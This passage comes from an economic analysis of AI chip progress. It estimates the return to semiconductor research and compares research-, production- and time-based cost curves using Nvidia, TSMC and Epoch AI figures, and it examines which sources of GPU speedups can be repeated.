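The estimate would depend on measurement choices even if growth had been steady. Output growth is measured fairly reliably. With Davidson's input growth of 5.4%, the return ranges from 4.7 to 5.7 across the confidence interval for Epoch AI's GPU trend. Using only the GPUs common in machine learning would give 6.2, and using only the best-value GPUs of each month would give 4.4.

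Growth in research input is much less certain than growth in output, mainly because researchers disagree about which firms' research improves chips. Bloom and colleagues recalculated their result with several different counts of research. The blog Nintil divided the same data differently in 2020, and Davidson reports the growth of Nvidia's budget. In the table, the return is output growth divided by research growth. Output growth is the 28% GPU trend for Nvidia and the 35% growth in transistors per chip for every other row.

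| Research counted | Period | Growth of research, per year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count, 41 firms (Bloom and colleagues) | 1971–2014 | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Baseline (same source) | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad count (same source) | 1971–2014 | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| TSMC and equipment makers (Nintil) | 1995–2015 | 10.5% | 3.3 |
| Nvidia alone (Davidson) | 2005–2021 | 14% | 2.0 |
| Intel alone (Bloom and colleagues) | 1971–2014 | 13.6% | 2.6 |

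The estimates for single firms are almost certainly too low. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the semiconductor research in the data in 1971, so most of the later growth in its research came from taking over a larger share of the industry's work. Nvidia's budget has the same problem, and its chips also depend on advances by TSMC, ASML and others whose spending doesn't appear in Nvidia's accounts.

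Nintil reports that between 2016 and 2020, the speed-test score of AMD's best desktop processors rose sixfold while Intel's rose 1.5-fold, although Intel had raised its research spending far more over the previous two decades. Nintil suspected that Intel had become worse at research, but conceded that AMD may have benefited from knowledge that Intel paid for. If so, neither firm's budget is a good measure of the research behind its chips, and the whole industry's research spending is a better basis for estimating the return.

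Even the industry total depends on how large firms are counted. In the narrow count, Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. For Intel, the industry's biggest spender, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so the count leaves out most of its budget. The broad count includes everything that dedicated chip firms spend. Davidson used the narrow series, with equipment makers included, but Epoch AI's starting figure of $100 billion includes all of Intel's $17.5 billion. GATE therefore applies a return estimated on narrow spending to a broad measure. Since the broad measure grew faster, the return that matches it should be lower than 5.2.

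The choice of deflator has a smaller effect. Nintil calculated that the research budgets of TSMC and the equipment makers rose about 15.6-fold in current dollars between 1995 and 2015, or 8.1-fold after dividing by the wages of skilled workers. The post reports an 8.3-fold rise after adjusting for consumer prices, but the inflation figure it quotes (55.5% over the period) implies a tenfold rise. With the tenfold rise, the return is 3.0, compared with 3.3 when deflating by wages. Skilled wages rose about one percentage point a year faster than prices over those twenty years. If the same gap held for Davidson's GPU estimate, deflating by wages would cut input growth from 5.4% to 4.4% and raise the return from 5.2 to 6.4. GATE counts research in real dollars, so consumer prices are the consistent choice there.

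Newer work on algorithms treats the price of research more carefully. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates the return to algorithmic research with the same ratio of growth rates, but calculates the growth of research effort from the growth of its inputs, each weighted by its share of spending. These inputs are human researchers, the computation they use for experiments, and the computation that runs AI systems doing research. The same method would suit chips, where engineers, test equipment and design software have their own prices, and it would show how much of a budget increase buys additional research. But it would still rely on steady growth, so it would not separate λ from φ.

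A lag between research and product would also affect the estimate, but only because growth in annual spending slowed from about 10% a year to about 4%. With a lag, today's chips come from research done when spending was growing faster. If the research behind the GPUs of 2006–2022 took place when cumulative input was growing 7% a year instead of 5.4%, the return would be 4.0.

### What the industry spends, and how fast that grows

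Epoch AI's $100 billion for 2025 is extrapolated from five firms' accounts for 2022. Davidson's estimate of about $80 billion for all semiconductor research in the same year comes from industry totals and is a useful check, since the two estimates agree to within a quarter. The figure is too broad as a measure of research aimed at AI hardware, because the semiconductor industry also makes memory, car electronics and phone chips. Davidson's rough guess for AI hardware research in the early 2020s is a few billion dollars a year. The figure may also be too narrow, because advances in materials and electronics eventually feed into chips, and research on computing and electronics as a whole comes to about $400 billion a year.

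Davidson suggests that the smaller category matters more in the short run, while engineers can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, and the larger one matters more in the long run, when progress requires new kinds of computers.

Extrapolating the $80 billion to 2025 gives about $92 billion if the budget grew 4.5% a year and about $133 billion if it grew 17%, both in 2022 dollars. Epoch AI's figure of $100 billion falls between them. An error of this size barely changes GATE's forecast, which depends much more on how fast spending grows from here.

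| Whose research spending | Period | Real growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry | 2000–2020 | about 4% |
| TSMC | Recent years, as of 2023 | 4% to 5% |
| ASML | 2016–2021 | 17% |
| Nvidia | 2016–2021 | 19% |
| *Needed to sustain 27.5% growth of H, return of 5.2* | | *5.3%* |
| *Needed to sustain 27.5% growth of H, return of 1.8* | | *15%* |

The industry's research was growing a little too slowly even for the higher return of 5.2. At 4% growth a year, price-performance would eventually double every 3.3 years with that return, and every nine or ten years with a return of 1.8. Research at the firms closest to AI was growing fast enough for either return, but those firms were a small part of the total. In the 2022 figures that *GATE* uses, Nvidia and ASML together spent $8.7 billion on research, about a tenth of the industry's total.

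If Nvidia and ASML keep increasing their research spending by 18% a year and the rest of the industry by 4%, total spending will grow about 5.5% a year at first, just enough to sustain the trend if the return is 5.2. After ten years the two firms would account for a third of all chip research, and total spending would be growing between 8% and 9% a year, well short of 15%. To reach 15%, firms growing as fast as these two would have to do nearly four-fifths of the industry's research.

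## Do costs fall with research, with production or with time?

Every estimate of the return to hardware research assumes that research makes chips cheaper. Two older forecasting rules leave research out. Cost falls over time under one and as producers make more units under the other.

Write c for the cost of a unit of computation, which is 1 ÷ H. The time rule generalises Moore's law:

c = c₀ × e^(−m × years)

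This is the fixed trend under another name, with m as its yearly rate. The production rule comes from Theodore Wright, who proposed in 1936 that the cost of building a given aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built. Economists call it Wright's law or the experience curve:

c = c₀ × (X ÷ X₀)^(−w)

X is cumulative production, the total made so far. With an exponent w of 0.33, each doubling of X cuts the cost by about 20%, since 2^(−0.33) is about 0.8. The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which workers and managers find better methods as they produce more. Under the research rule, which GATE's equation follows, costs fall only if somebody pays for research, however much time passes or however much is produced.

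### A near tie across 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, beer and aluminium, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting to test six rules for predicting costs. For each technology, they chose a past year, fitted every rule to only the earlier data, forecast the later costs, and compared the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. They repeated this with different starting years.

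The rule based on production gave the best forecasts, and the rule based on time was nearly as accurate. The time rule did slightly worse at long horizons, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The size of the errors depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the rule. None of the six rules used research spending, so the comparison is not evidence for or against GATE's equation.

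D. Sahal had suggested the reason for such a tie in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, the number of years elapsed is proportional to the logarithm of X. Substituting that into the time rule turns it into the production rule, with

w = m ÷ g

If costs fall 10% a year (m) while cumulative production grows 30% a year (g), the exponent w in Wright's law is m ÷ g, or one third, and Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast for as long as both rates hold. Nagy and colleagues measured m, g and w separately for each technology and found that w was close to m ÷ g for almost all of them.

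Later tests gave similar results. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, added random shocks to the time rule and found that it described the size of forecast errors well across 53 technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again finds the production rule only slightly more accurate, and when one rule missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. A review, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), describes a comparison for six energy technologies in which both rules and the experts tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

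Only a sharp change in the growth rate of production can show whether costs fall with production or with time, and Nagy and colleagues had too few such changes in their data to attempt the test.

### Nordhaus's objection

Cheaper goods also sell better, so falling costs raise production even if production teaches nobody anything. The economist William Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that estimates of learning are therefore biased upward. In Nordhaus's model, cost falls by a percent a year with time and by b percent for each 1% rise in cumulative production. Demand grows by d percent a year for outside reasons and rises by ε percent when the price falls 1%. Anyone who plots cost against production and ignores time will measure

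measured exponent = (a + b × d) ÷ (a × ε + d)

This is larger than the true b whenever b × ε is less than 1.

AI chips show how large the bias could be. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, or 83% compounded continuously. Price-performance accounts for 27.5 points of that, which leaves about 56 for growth in spending. Suppose that production has no effect on cost (b = 0), that chips improve 27.5% a year with time alone, and that buyers raise their budgets 56% a year whatever chips cost (so ε = 1). The measured exponent would then be 27.5 ÷ (27.5 + 56), or 0.33. An analyst would report that costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, the figure Wright found for aeroplanes, even though production had no effect on cost.

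When production grows smoothly, fitting a time trend and an experience curve together does not reliably separate their effects. The two are nearly the same line, so small changes in the data change the estimates a lot. Nagy and colleagues tried Nordhaus's rule, which combines the two, and dropped it because it fitted past data well but forecast badly.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reviews the replies to this problem. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007) found that adding a time trend could shrink the experience effect dramatically. But when the model also included research spending, the trend mostly absorbed the effect of research, and the experience effect held fairly steady. Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues (2015) derived conditions under which experience can serve as a proxy for the true causes and still give exponents that climate models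 can use. Neither study removes the bias in general, and neither concerned chips.

### What wartime factories add

Lafond and colleagues studied American military production during the Second World War because orders followed the needs of the battlefield rather than price. Orders also rose, levelled off and fell, so cumulative production did not grow in step with time. For example, Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars peaked at about 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

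They estimated both effects in three sets of data:

| Wartime data | Series | Saving per doubling of cumulative production | Saving per month from time alone | Time's share of the total decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs of munitions | 523 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by army branch | 7 of 10 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

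Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. The results in the first two rows are more robust than those in the third, where the effect of experience disappeared once they allowed each branch its own time trend. They had no monthly figures for research on each product, so some of the effect they attribute to experience could come from research that grew alongside it. They doubt that this explains their results, because military research mostly aimed to make weapons better rather than cheaper.

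Pressure on capacity also seems to matter. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by necessity*, found that wartime plants met surging demand by improving production methods, outsourcing and reducing absenteeism, mainly where capacity was tightest. Chip factories running at full capacity for AI customers may be in a similar position.

War factories, though, mostly repeated fixed designs, while much of the progress in chips comes with new ones. The recent boom is a rough test of whether production drives costs over short periods. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Price-performance rose fastest after mid-2024, when Nvidia's Blackwell design took over, and not around the 2023 surge, as it should have if production drove costs that quickly.

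The price of an unchanged design gives similar evidence. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or almost three and a half doublings every two years. If prices fell 20% with each doubling, the H100 should have lost over half its price between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it fell 13%, from $30,000 to $26,000. Manufacturing cost may have fallen faster if Nvidia's margin rose. Still, buyers gained much less from Nvidia's experience of making millions of H100s than from the chip's successor.

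### Adding research to the curve

Energy economists often combine learning by doing with learning by research in a two-factor curve:

c = c₀ × (X ÷ X₀)^(−b) × (K ÷ K₀)^(−r)

K is cumulative research spending and r is the return to it, as in Davidson's formula. The curve attributes the entire fall in cost to research if b is zero, and it reduces to Wright's curve if r is zero.

To fit present growth rates for chips, b and r need only satisfy

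b × 83% + r × 5.4% = 27.5%

where 5.4% is Davidson's figure for the growth of cumulative chip research. A b of zero with an r of 5.1 fits perfectly. So does a b of 0.33 with no return to research, or a b of 0.165 with an r of 2.5. Davidson's 5.2 therefore assumes that production contributed nothing, and any learning by doing would lower it.

The effects of research and production are even harder to separate because sales pay for research. In a study of a large chemical producer, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) found the tightest link between production and falling costs in products for which the firm had run specific research projects. They argued that a firm with a lot of future output has more reason to look for a cheaper process because it can apply the savings to more units. If chips work the same way, much of the effect of production on costs is an effect of research financed by chip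 buyers.

### What counts as production

The natural unit of production for an AI experience curve is the FLOP, since that is what buyers want, but better chips raise the number of FLOP shipped. If buyers spent the same amount every year and chips improved with time alone, FLOP shipped would double every 2.5 years, as price-performance does. In the long run, an analyst would find that cost halves with each doubling of production, a learning rate of 50%, even though factories hadn't increased their wafer output.

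Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice the computing power, because the mix had shifted to better chips. Measuring production in FLOP therefore counts the increase of about a fifth in computing power per chip as extra production.

Measuring production by the number of chips creates a different problem, because chips in 2025 are much more expensive and powerful than chips in 2016. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch and has about 200 times the performance. A curve of cost per chip against chips made would slope upward, even though the cost of a given amount of performance fell.

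Wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, are a better measure of manufacturing experience. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* gives the chipmaker's projection for AI accelerators, which works out at 60% a year, compounded continuously. FLOP capacity grew about twice as fast, at 119%. Fitting price-performance growth of 40% a year, the rate for 2023 to 2025, gives:

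| Unit of experience | Growth per year | Exponent w | Saving per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 119% | 0.33 | 21% |
| Wafers | 60% | 0.67 | 37% |

Both rows describe the same history, but a modeller who applies the rate from one row to growth in the other will get the wrong forecast. Using the wafer rate with FLOP growth, for example, would double the predicted pace of progress. Wafer counts also measure only experience in manufacturing, not in design.

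### Ten times the money

Restating a FLOP-based curve in dollars makes it comparable with GATE. Each dollar adds H to cumulative production X, and H rises in proportion to X^w, so H rises in proportion to D^(w ÷ (1 − w)), where D is the total spent on AI chips to date. If w is 0.33, the exponent on D is 0.49.

Epoch AI's quarterly data put spending on AI chips at about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. Earlier years add little, so cumulative spending, D, is about $355 billion. If the world keeps buying $200 billion of chips a year, D reaches $2.36 trillion after ten years, 6.6 times its starting value, and price-performance rises by a factor of 6.6^0.49, or about 2.5. Buying $2 trillion a year takes D to about $20 trillion and gives a 7.3-fold gain.

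The table compares these results with those from the other rules. Every row starts from price-performance growth of 27.5% a year, chip purchases of $200 billion and research spending of $100 billion, with no ceiling. The half-and-half row uses the even split from the wartime study.

| Rule | Gain in H over ten years, budgets flat | Chip purchases ten times higher | Research ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
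| Time | 15.6-fold | 15.6-fold | 15.6-fold |
| Production | 2.5-fold | 7.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Half time, half production | 6.8-fold | 11-fold | 6.8-fold |
| Research, λ = 0.14, return of 1.8 | 12-fold | 12-fold | 28-fold |
| Research, λ = 1, return of 5.2 | 9-fold | 9-fold | 14,000-fold |

The production rule gives by far the slowest progress, even with purchases ten times higher. It fits the recent trend only because spending on chips was growing by roughly 56% a year, and in the example that growth stops. Nobody can expect budgets to grow at that pace for another decade, so under the production rule chips should improve much more slowly as spending levels off. Under the research rule with GATE's λ, the levelling off has little effect on progress.

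The gap between the two research rows is much larger than the gap between the time and production rules, so the research rule's result depends heavily on the modeller's choice of λ. The last figure is implausible as a forecast because a λ of 1 assumes no duplicated effort.

### When to buy

Under the time rule, the same money buys twice as much computation in two and a half years, so a planner's only reason to buy chips now is to use them now.

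Under the production rule, buyers have a reason to buy early, because today's purchases make future chips cheaper. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) treats the choice as an investment problem in which current production shifts the whole range of possible future costs. In GATE, purchases don't lower future chip costs, and adjustment costs make chips more expensive when the planner buys them quickly. The planner may still buy early to train AI and raise output, but has to fund research separately to make chips cheaper.

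If the planner spends an extra $100 billion on chips in the first year, the production rule makes price-performance about 8% higher at the end of the year, and the planner also has the chips. With a half-and-half split between time and production, the gain is about 4%. In GATE, spending the money on chips doesn't change price-performance, while spending it on research raises price-performance by about 3%.

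Even a moderate production effect would therefore be as large as the research effect that GATE does include, so the assumption is worth testing. However, the slow fall in the H100's price suggests that the production effect for AI chips is well below half.

Leaving production out also keeps the planner's problem solvable. *GATE* optimises the path of spending, and *FTT:Power* (2012), which describes a model of the electricity sector, notes that experience curves can leave an optimisation model with several best solutions or none. A small early purchase can make one technology cheaper than another, and the cheaper one then keeps attracting more purchases. *FTT:Power* avoids this problem by simulating how investors respond to prices instead of searching for an optimum.

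## What has made chips cheaper, and is that source running out?

Whether research, production or time drives the fall in chip costs, engineers achieved it through specific changes to chips, some of which can be made only once. Estimates of the return to research based on past data include these one-time gains, so how well they predict future returns depends on how many such gains remain.

### Smaller, faster and no hotter

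A processor does arithmetic by turning tiny electrical switches, called transistors, on and off. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same proportion. After a typical shrink of 30%, the transistor takes up half the area and switches about 1.4 times as fast. Its power use, which is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, changes by a factor of 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors without giving off more heat. It does 2.8 times as much computation, because it has twice as many transistors and each switches 1.4 times as fast.

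This rule, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because of leakage. A transistor lets a little current through even when it is off, and lowering the voltage at which it switches on by 0.1 volt increases this leakage about tenfold. Designers therefore stopped lowering supply voltages at around one volt. With voltage fixed, a 30% shrink cuts the power of each transistor by only 30% while twice as many fit in the same area, so each square millimetre gives off 40% more heat even at the same clock speed.

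Desktop processors have run at a few billion cycles a second ever since. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, which does little for a program that must run its steps in order. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, recounts a 2018 lecture in which John Hennessy and David Patterson said that single-core speed rose 52% a year in the 1980s and 3% a year by 2018. They recommended chips designed for one kind of work. Their example was Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of an ordinary processor.

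The end of Dennard scaling probably caused much of the slowdown in FLOP per dollar growth after 2008 in Davidson's data. Specialised chips didn't make up for the whole loss, at least by the usual measure.

### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

Transistors kept shrinking after 2005, and for some years they also kept getting cheaper. The cost of a transistor is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. The economist Kenneth Flamm, in *Measuring Moore's Law* (drafted in 2017 and published in 2021), describes how each new generation of manufacturing, or node, made features 30% smaller and so doubled the number of transistors in a given area. While this continued, the cost of a transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year, which is the decline expected if density doubles every two to three years and the cost of a wafer stays the same.

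However, newer nodes need more manufacturing steps and more expensive machines, so wafer costs have risen. If density doubles while a wafer costs 40% more, the cost per transistor falls 30%, but if the wafer cost also doubles, the cost per transistor stays the same.

Zvi Or-Bach, chief executive of the chip company MonolithIC 3D, claimed in 2014 that this second case had begun at the 28-nanometre node, which TSMC had put into mass production around 2012. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google told a leading transistor technology conference that the usual 30% fall had "stalled at 28 nm" and that costs had stayed flat from one generation to the next. According to PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago*, Google's figures put the cost per transistor slightly higher at 5 and 3 nanometres than at 28.

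The early evidence for the claim was weak. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, reports on its blog that Greg Yeric of ARM Research traced all the graphs of rising transistor costs to a single report from the consultancy IBS. That report relied on a model, because chipmakers publish very little about their costs. *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Sekar, 2016) cited another IBS table as confirmation of the claim. Or-Bach's company also had a commercial interest in the claim, since it specialises in stacking circuits in three dimensions, an alternative to shrinking them. Intel said its own costs were still on track but kept its wafer cost secret.

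Two Nvidia chips allow a rough check. The K20X of 2012, made at 28 nanometres, has about 7 billion transistors on 561 square millimetres. The H100, made on a 5-nanometre-class process, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, nearly eight times the density. Outside estimates put a 28-nanometre wafer at about $3,000 and a 5-nanometre one at about $17,000, a little under six times as much. On these estimates, the cost per transistor fell by about a quarter over five nodes. At the old rate of 30% a node, it would have fallen by 83%. Shah's "flat" is therefore a slight exaggeration, but the decline was clearly much slower than before.

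Transistors seem to cost more on TSMC's newest process than on the previous one. TSMC advertises a density gain of about 15% for 2 nanometres over 3 nanometres, so a 2-nanometre transistor is cheaper only if the wafer costs less than about 15% more. Press reports in 2024 and 2025 put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at roughly $30,000 and a 3-nanometre wafer at roughly $20,000. If those prices are right, the cost per transistor has risen by about 30%. TSMC doesn't publish its prices and large customers negotiate their own, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

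Price statistics can't settle the matter. Flamm complained in a 2017 talk that private data on semiconductor prices were getting worse, probably because the industry had consolidated, and that American public data didn't exist. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* describes work by the economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who argue that the official price index is misleading because it follows the listed price of the same product over time. Every new chip enters as a separate item, so the index misses the improvement that the new chip brings. The H100's price, for example, fell only 13% in two years, while its successor offered about 75% more computation per dollar.

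Transistors make up little of the price of an AI chip. About 60 chips of the H100's size fit on a wafer, so at $17,000 a wafer the silicon in each costs less than $300, or 1% of the $30,000 selling price. If half the chips were faulty, it would still be only 2%. Memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit account for most of the rest. Nvidia can therefore use more expensive silicon for a long time before it has to raise prices. The more pressing limit is how much computation engineers can get out of one chip.

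### What the thousandfold gain consists of

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published the best-known account of where the gains came from. His slides for *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) break a thousandfold rise in single-chip speed over ten years into its contributing factors. Later slides, hosted by the National Academies, extend the record to the B200, the Blackwell chip that followed the H100. Dividing the later factors by the earlier ones gives the gain from the H100 to the B200.

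| Source of gain | K20X to H100, ten years | K20X to B200, twelve years | H100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× | 2× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | none |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 1.2× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | none |
| Larger chip area | not listed | 2× | 2× |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× | 4.8× |

The largest factor is the use of fewer bits for each number. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length in bits, so about 16 8-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 32-bit multiplier. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors. Another source is complex instructions, single commands that start a whole matrix multiplication, where older chips needed a command for each small step. A third is sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips can double their speed this way,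 but only when half of a model's weights are zeros in the right places.

Dally credits process improvements with only a 2.5× gain, which is probably too low. The H100 has about 11 times as many transistors as the K20X and runs at about 2.5 times the clock speed, since early GPUs ran well below the limit that other processors had already reached. Together, those two changes give 28×. Multiplying by 16× for number formats and 2× for sparsity gives about 900×, nearly the whole gain. By this count, the complex instructions were mostly a way for Nvidia to use its extra transistors, and it would have had few of those without a denser process.

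The two accounts agree about the number formats and that the latest step looks different from the earlier ones. From the H100 to the B200, using numbers half as long gave a factor of 2, joining two large pieces of silicon into one chip gave another factor of 2, and everything else gave only 1.2×.

Much of the headline gain disappears when it is measured as computation per dollar. A fivefold gain becomes 2.5-fold if a 4-bit operation counts as half an 8-bit one. Epoch AI makes that adjustment and rates a Blackwell GB200 at 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar, which implies that the newer chip costs about 40% more.

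Counting bits doesn't fully remove the effect of number formats. Blackwell's second version, the GB300, reaches 2.33 on the same scale. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* lists only two differences on paper between the versions: 50% more memory and 50% faster 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's measure ignores memory, so the rise from 1.76 to 2.33 must come from the 4-bit speed, which doesn't help a laboratory that trains in 8-bit numbers.

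### Which of these can engineers do again?

Chips have gone from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers in three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. Each recent halving has doubled speed, so the remaining two should give at most about a fourfold gain, and accuracy suffers at such short lengths. Training usually needs more bits than running a finished model. GATE's starting value of 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar matches the H100's 16-bit speed, so moving to 4-bit training would still raise that value fourfold. This one-time gain equals five years of progress at the usual rate.

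Complex instructions offer even less room for further gains. An earlier version of the same slides, from the MLSys conference on machine-learning systems, shows how much energy each kind of instruction uses for arithmetic and how much for overhead, such as fetching and decoding the instruction.

| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead | Overhead in picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-and-add | 1.5 picojoules | 2,000% | 30 |
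| Four-element product, 16-bit | 6 | 500% | 30 |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 110 | 22% | 24 |
| Matrix multiplication, 8-bit | 160 | 16% | 26 |

The energy overhead per command barely changes, at 24 to 30 picojoules. Nvidia's engineers made it matter much less by giving each command a hundred times as much arithmetic to do. Removing the overhead completely would now save about 14% of the energy the chip uses for these operations.

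Sparsity could double speed again only if three-quarters of a model's weights were zeros. Nvidia will keep joining pieces of silicon together, since one piece can't grow much beyond the H100's size on current equipment. But two pieces cost about twice as much to make as one, so joining them raises speed per chip far more than speed per dollar.

That leaves the manufacturing process, which engineers can keep improving until they reach physical limits. At Dally's rate of 2.5× in ten years, these improvements would double a chip's speed every seven and a half years. Gains that nobody has listed yet could add to this. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports Dally's view that engineers must now invent and validate new ingredients for each new processor, whereas an earlier generation could rely on the physics of shrinking transistors. Some companies have specialised their chips further. Groq's chip,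 for example, keeps its memory next to the arithmetic circuits and uses no separate memory chips.

### Price is not cost

Because H depends on the purchase price, it moves with the seller's margin. The price equals the cost of making a chip divided by one minus that margin. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 57% in the financial year ending January 2023 to 75% two years later. A product that cost $1,000 to make would have sold for about $2,300 at a 57% margin and $4,000 at 75%. That 72% increase would offset about two years of ordinary progress in H. The margin covers everything Nvidia sells, and its sales were shifting towards data-centre chips, so the margin on any single chip probably rose less.

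Margins also distort comparisons between companies. *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a test in November 2026 in which Amazon's Trainium3 chip was 4% faster than Nvidia's GB300 but delivered up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar. Amazon designs Trainium for its own data centres and doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on it, which probably explains a good part of the difference in performance per dollar.

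Export rules have had an even larger effect. Nvidia made the slower H20 so that it could still sell chips in China under American restrictions. In Epoch AI's figures, the H20 gave less than a third of the H100's computation per dollar, yet customers spent about $18 billion on it in 2024 and 2025 because they had few alternatives. It also had more memory bandwidth than the H100, which matters a great deal for running models but isn't included in a count of FLOP.

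Memory instead raised the cost of AI chips in 2026, when demand from AI data centres made it scarce and expensive. If memory makes up a fifth of a chip's price and doubles in cost, the chip becomes 20% more expensive and H falls by a sixth, which cancels about eight months of progress. If supply recovers, H will rise again without any new research. A modeller who fitted the research equation to data from these years would mistake the fall and the rise for changes in research productivity.

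### What a FLOP count leaves out

FLOP/s measures how fast a chip could calculate if data always arrived in time. Well-tuned AI workloads reach 35% to 50% of that speed, and others reach as little as 10% to 20%.

According to slides by Dally, the H100 does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers and reads 3 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory, which is about 670 operations for every byte. When a language model writes a token, the chip has to read each weight it uses, and does about two operations with it. A chip that served one user would therefore use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Operators use more of that capacity by serving hundreds of users at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, and AI agents have very long conversations because they work through long tasks in many steps. Large models also need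 many chips, which spend time waiting for one another's data.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, compares chips in a way that accounts for memory and communication between them (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that, on this index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second. The GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much, so it provides about 15 times the capacity per dollar. Each chip in a rack that links 72 of them has about 1.9 times the capacity it would have in a group of eight.

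The index gives a similar result when applied to sales. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew almost twice as fast as its 8-bit computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

These results don't mean that H should have risen 15-fold. The index covers running models, not training them, and it covers the kind of work the H100 is least suited to. Nvidia designed that chip before agents with long conversations were common, so some of the gain comes from fitting chips to a new job, which is another change that engineers can't repeat indefinitely.

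Any measure of delivered performance also reflects software. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that the same AMD chip, the MI355X, ran one model at 192 tokens a second in February and at 3,660 in May, after three changes to an open-source program. In GATE, such a gain belongs in the software factor S.

Delivered performance also depends on the test. Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, says that the company's newest system, Vera Rubin, does up to 30 times as much agentic work per megawatt as the GB300. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 in the September 2026 round of the industry's MLPerf tests. Both can be true because Nvidia's figure is for the workload and speed per user that suit the new system best. The choice of speed per user can change a result greatly.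 Nexithon Technologies reports that a Vera Rubin system produced about 49,000 tokens a second for 1,536 simultaneous requests and 800 for five, but each of the five users got their answer five times as fast.

Bandwidth wouldn't be a good replacement for FLOP/s either. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the usual measure, the bandwidth of separate memory chips, is zero for Groq's design, although Groq's chip moves data about 15 times as fast as a B200. FLOP per dollar is still the most practical unit for a model that runs to 2050, mainly because it has a long historical record, though it describes the cost of training better than the cost of running agents.

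### What this does to the return to research

Davidson's return of 5.2 comes from the growth of FLOP per dollar in GPUs between 2006 and 2022. That series counts 32-bit operations, so it leaves out the gains from shorter number formats, although the industry's research spending produced those gains too. Including them changes the estimate a great deal. The table uses Davidson's figure of 5.4% a year for the growth of research input, and its rates are continuously compounded.

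| What counts as progress | Growth per year | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit FLOP per dollar (Davidson's measure) | 28% | 5.2 |
| The same, plus Dally's 16× from number formats | 56% | 10 |
| Dally's process gains alone | 9% | 1.7 |

The bottom row is pessimistic because it assumes that designers find nothing new, and Dally's list probably understates the gain from the manufacturing process. It also measures speed per chip, not per dollar. The trend in the middle row can't continue, because it would need another 16-fold gain from shorter numbers in the next decade, but at most a fourfold gain remains.

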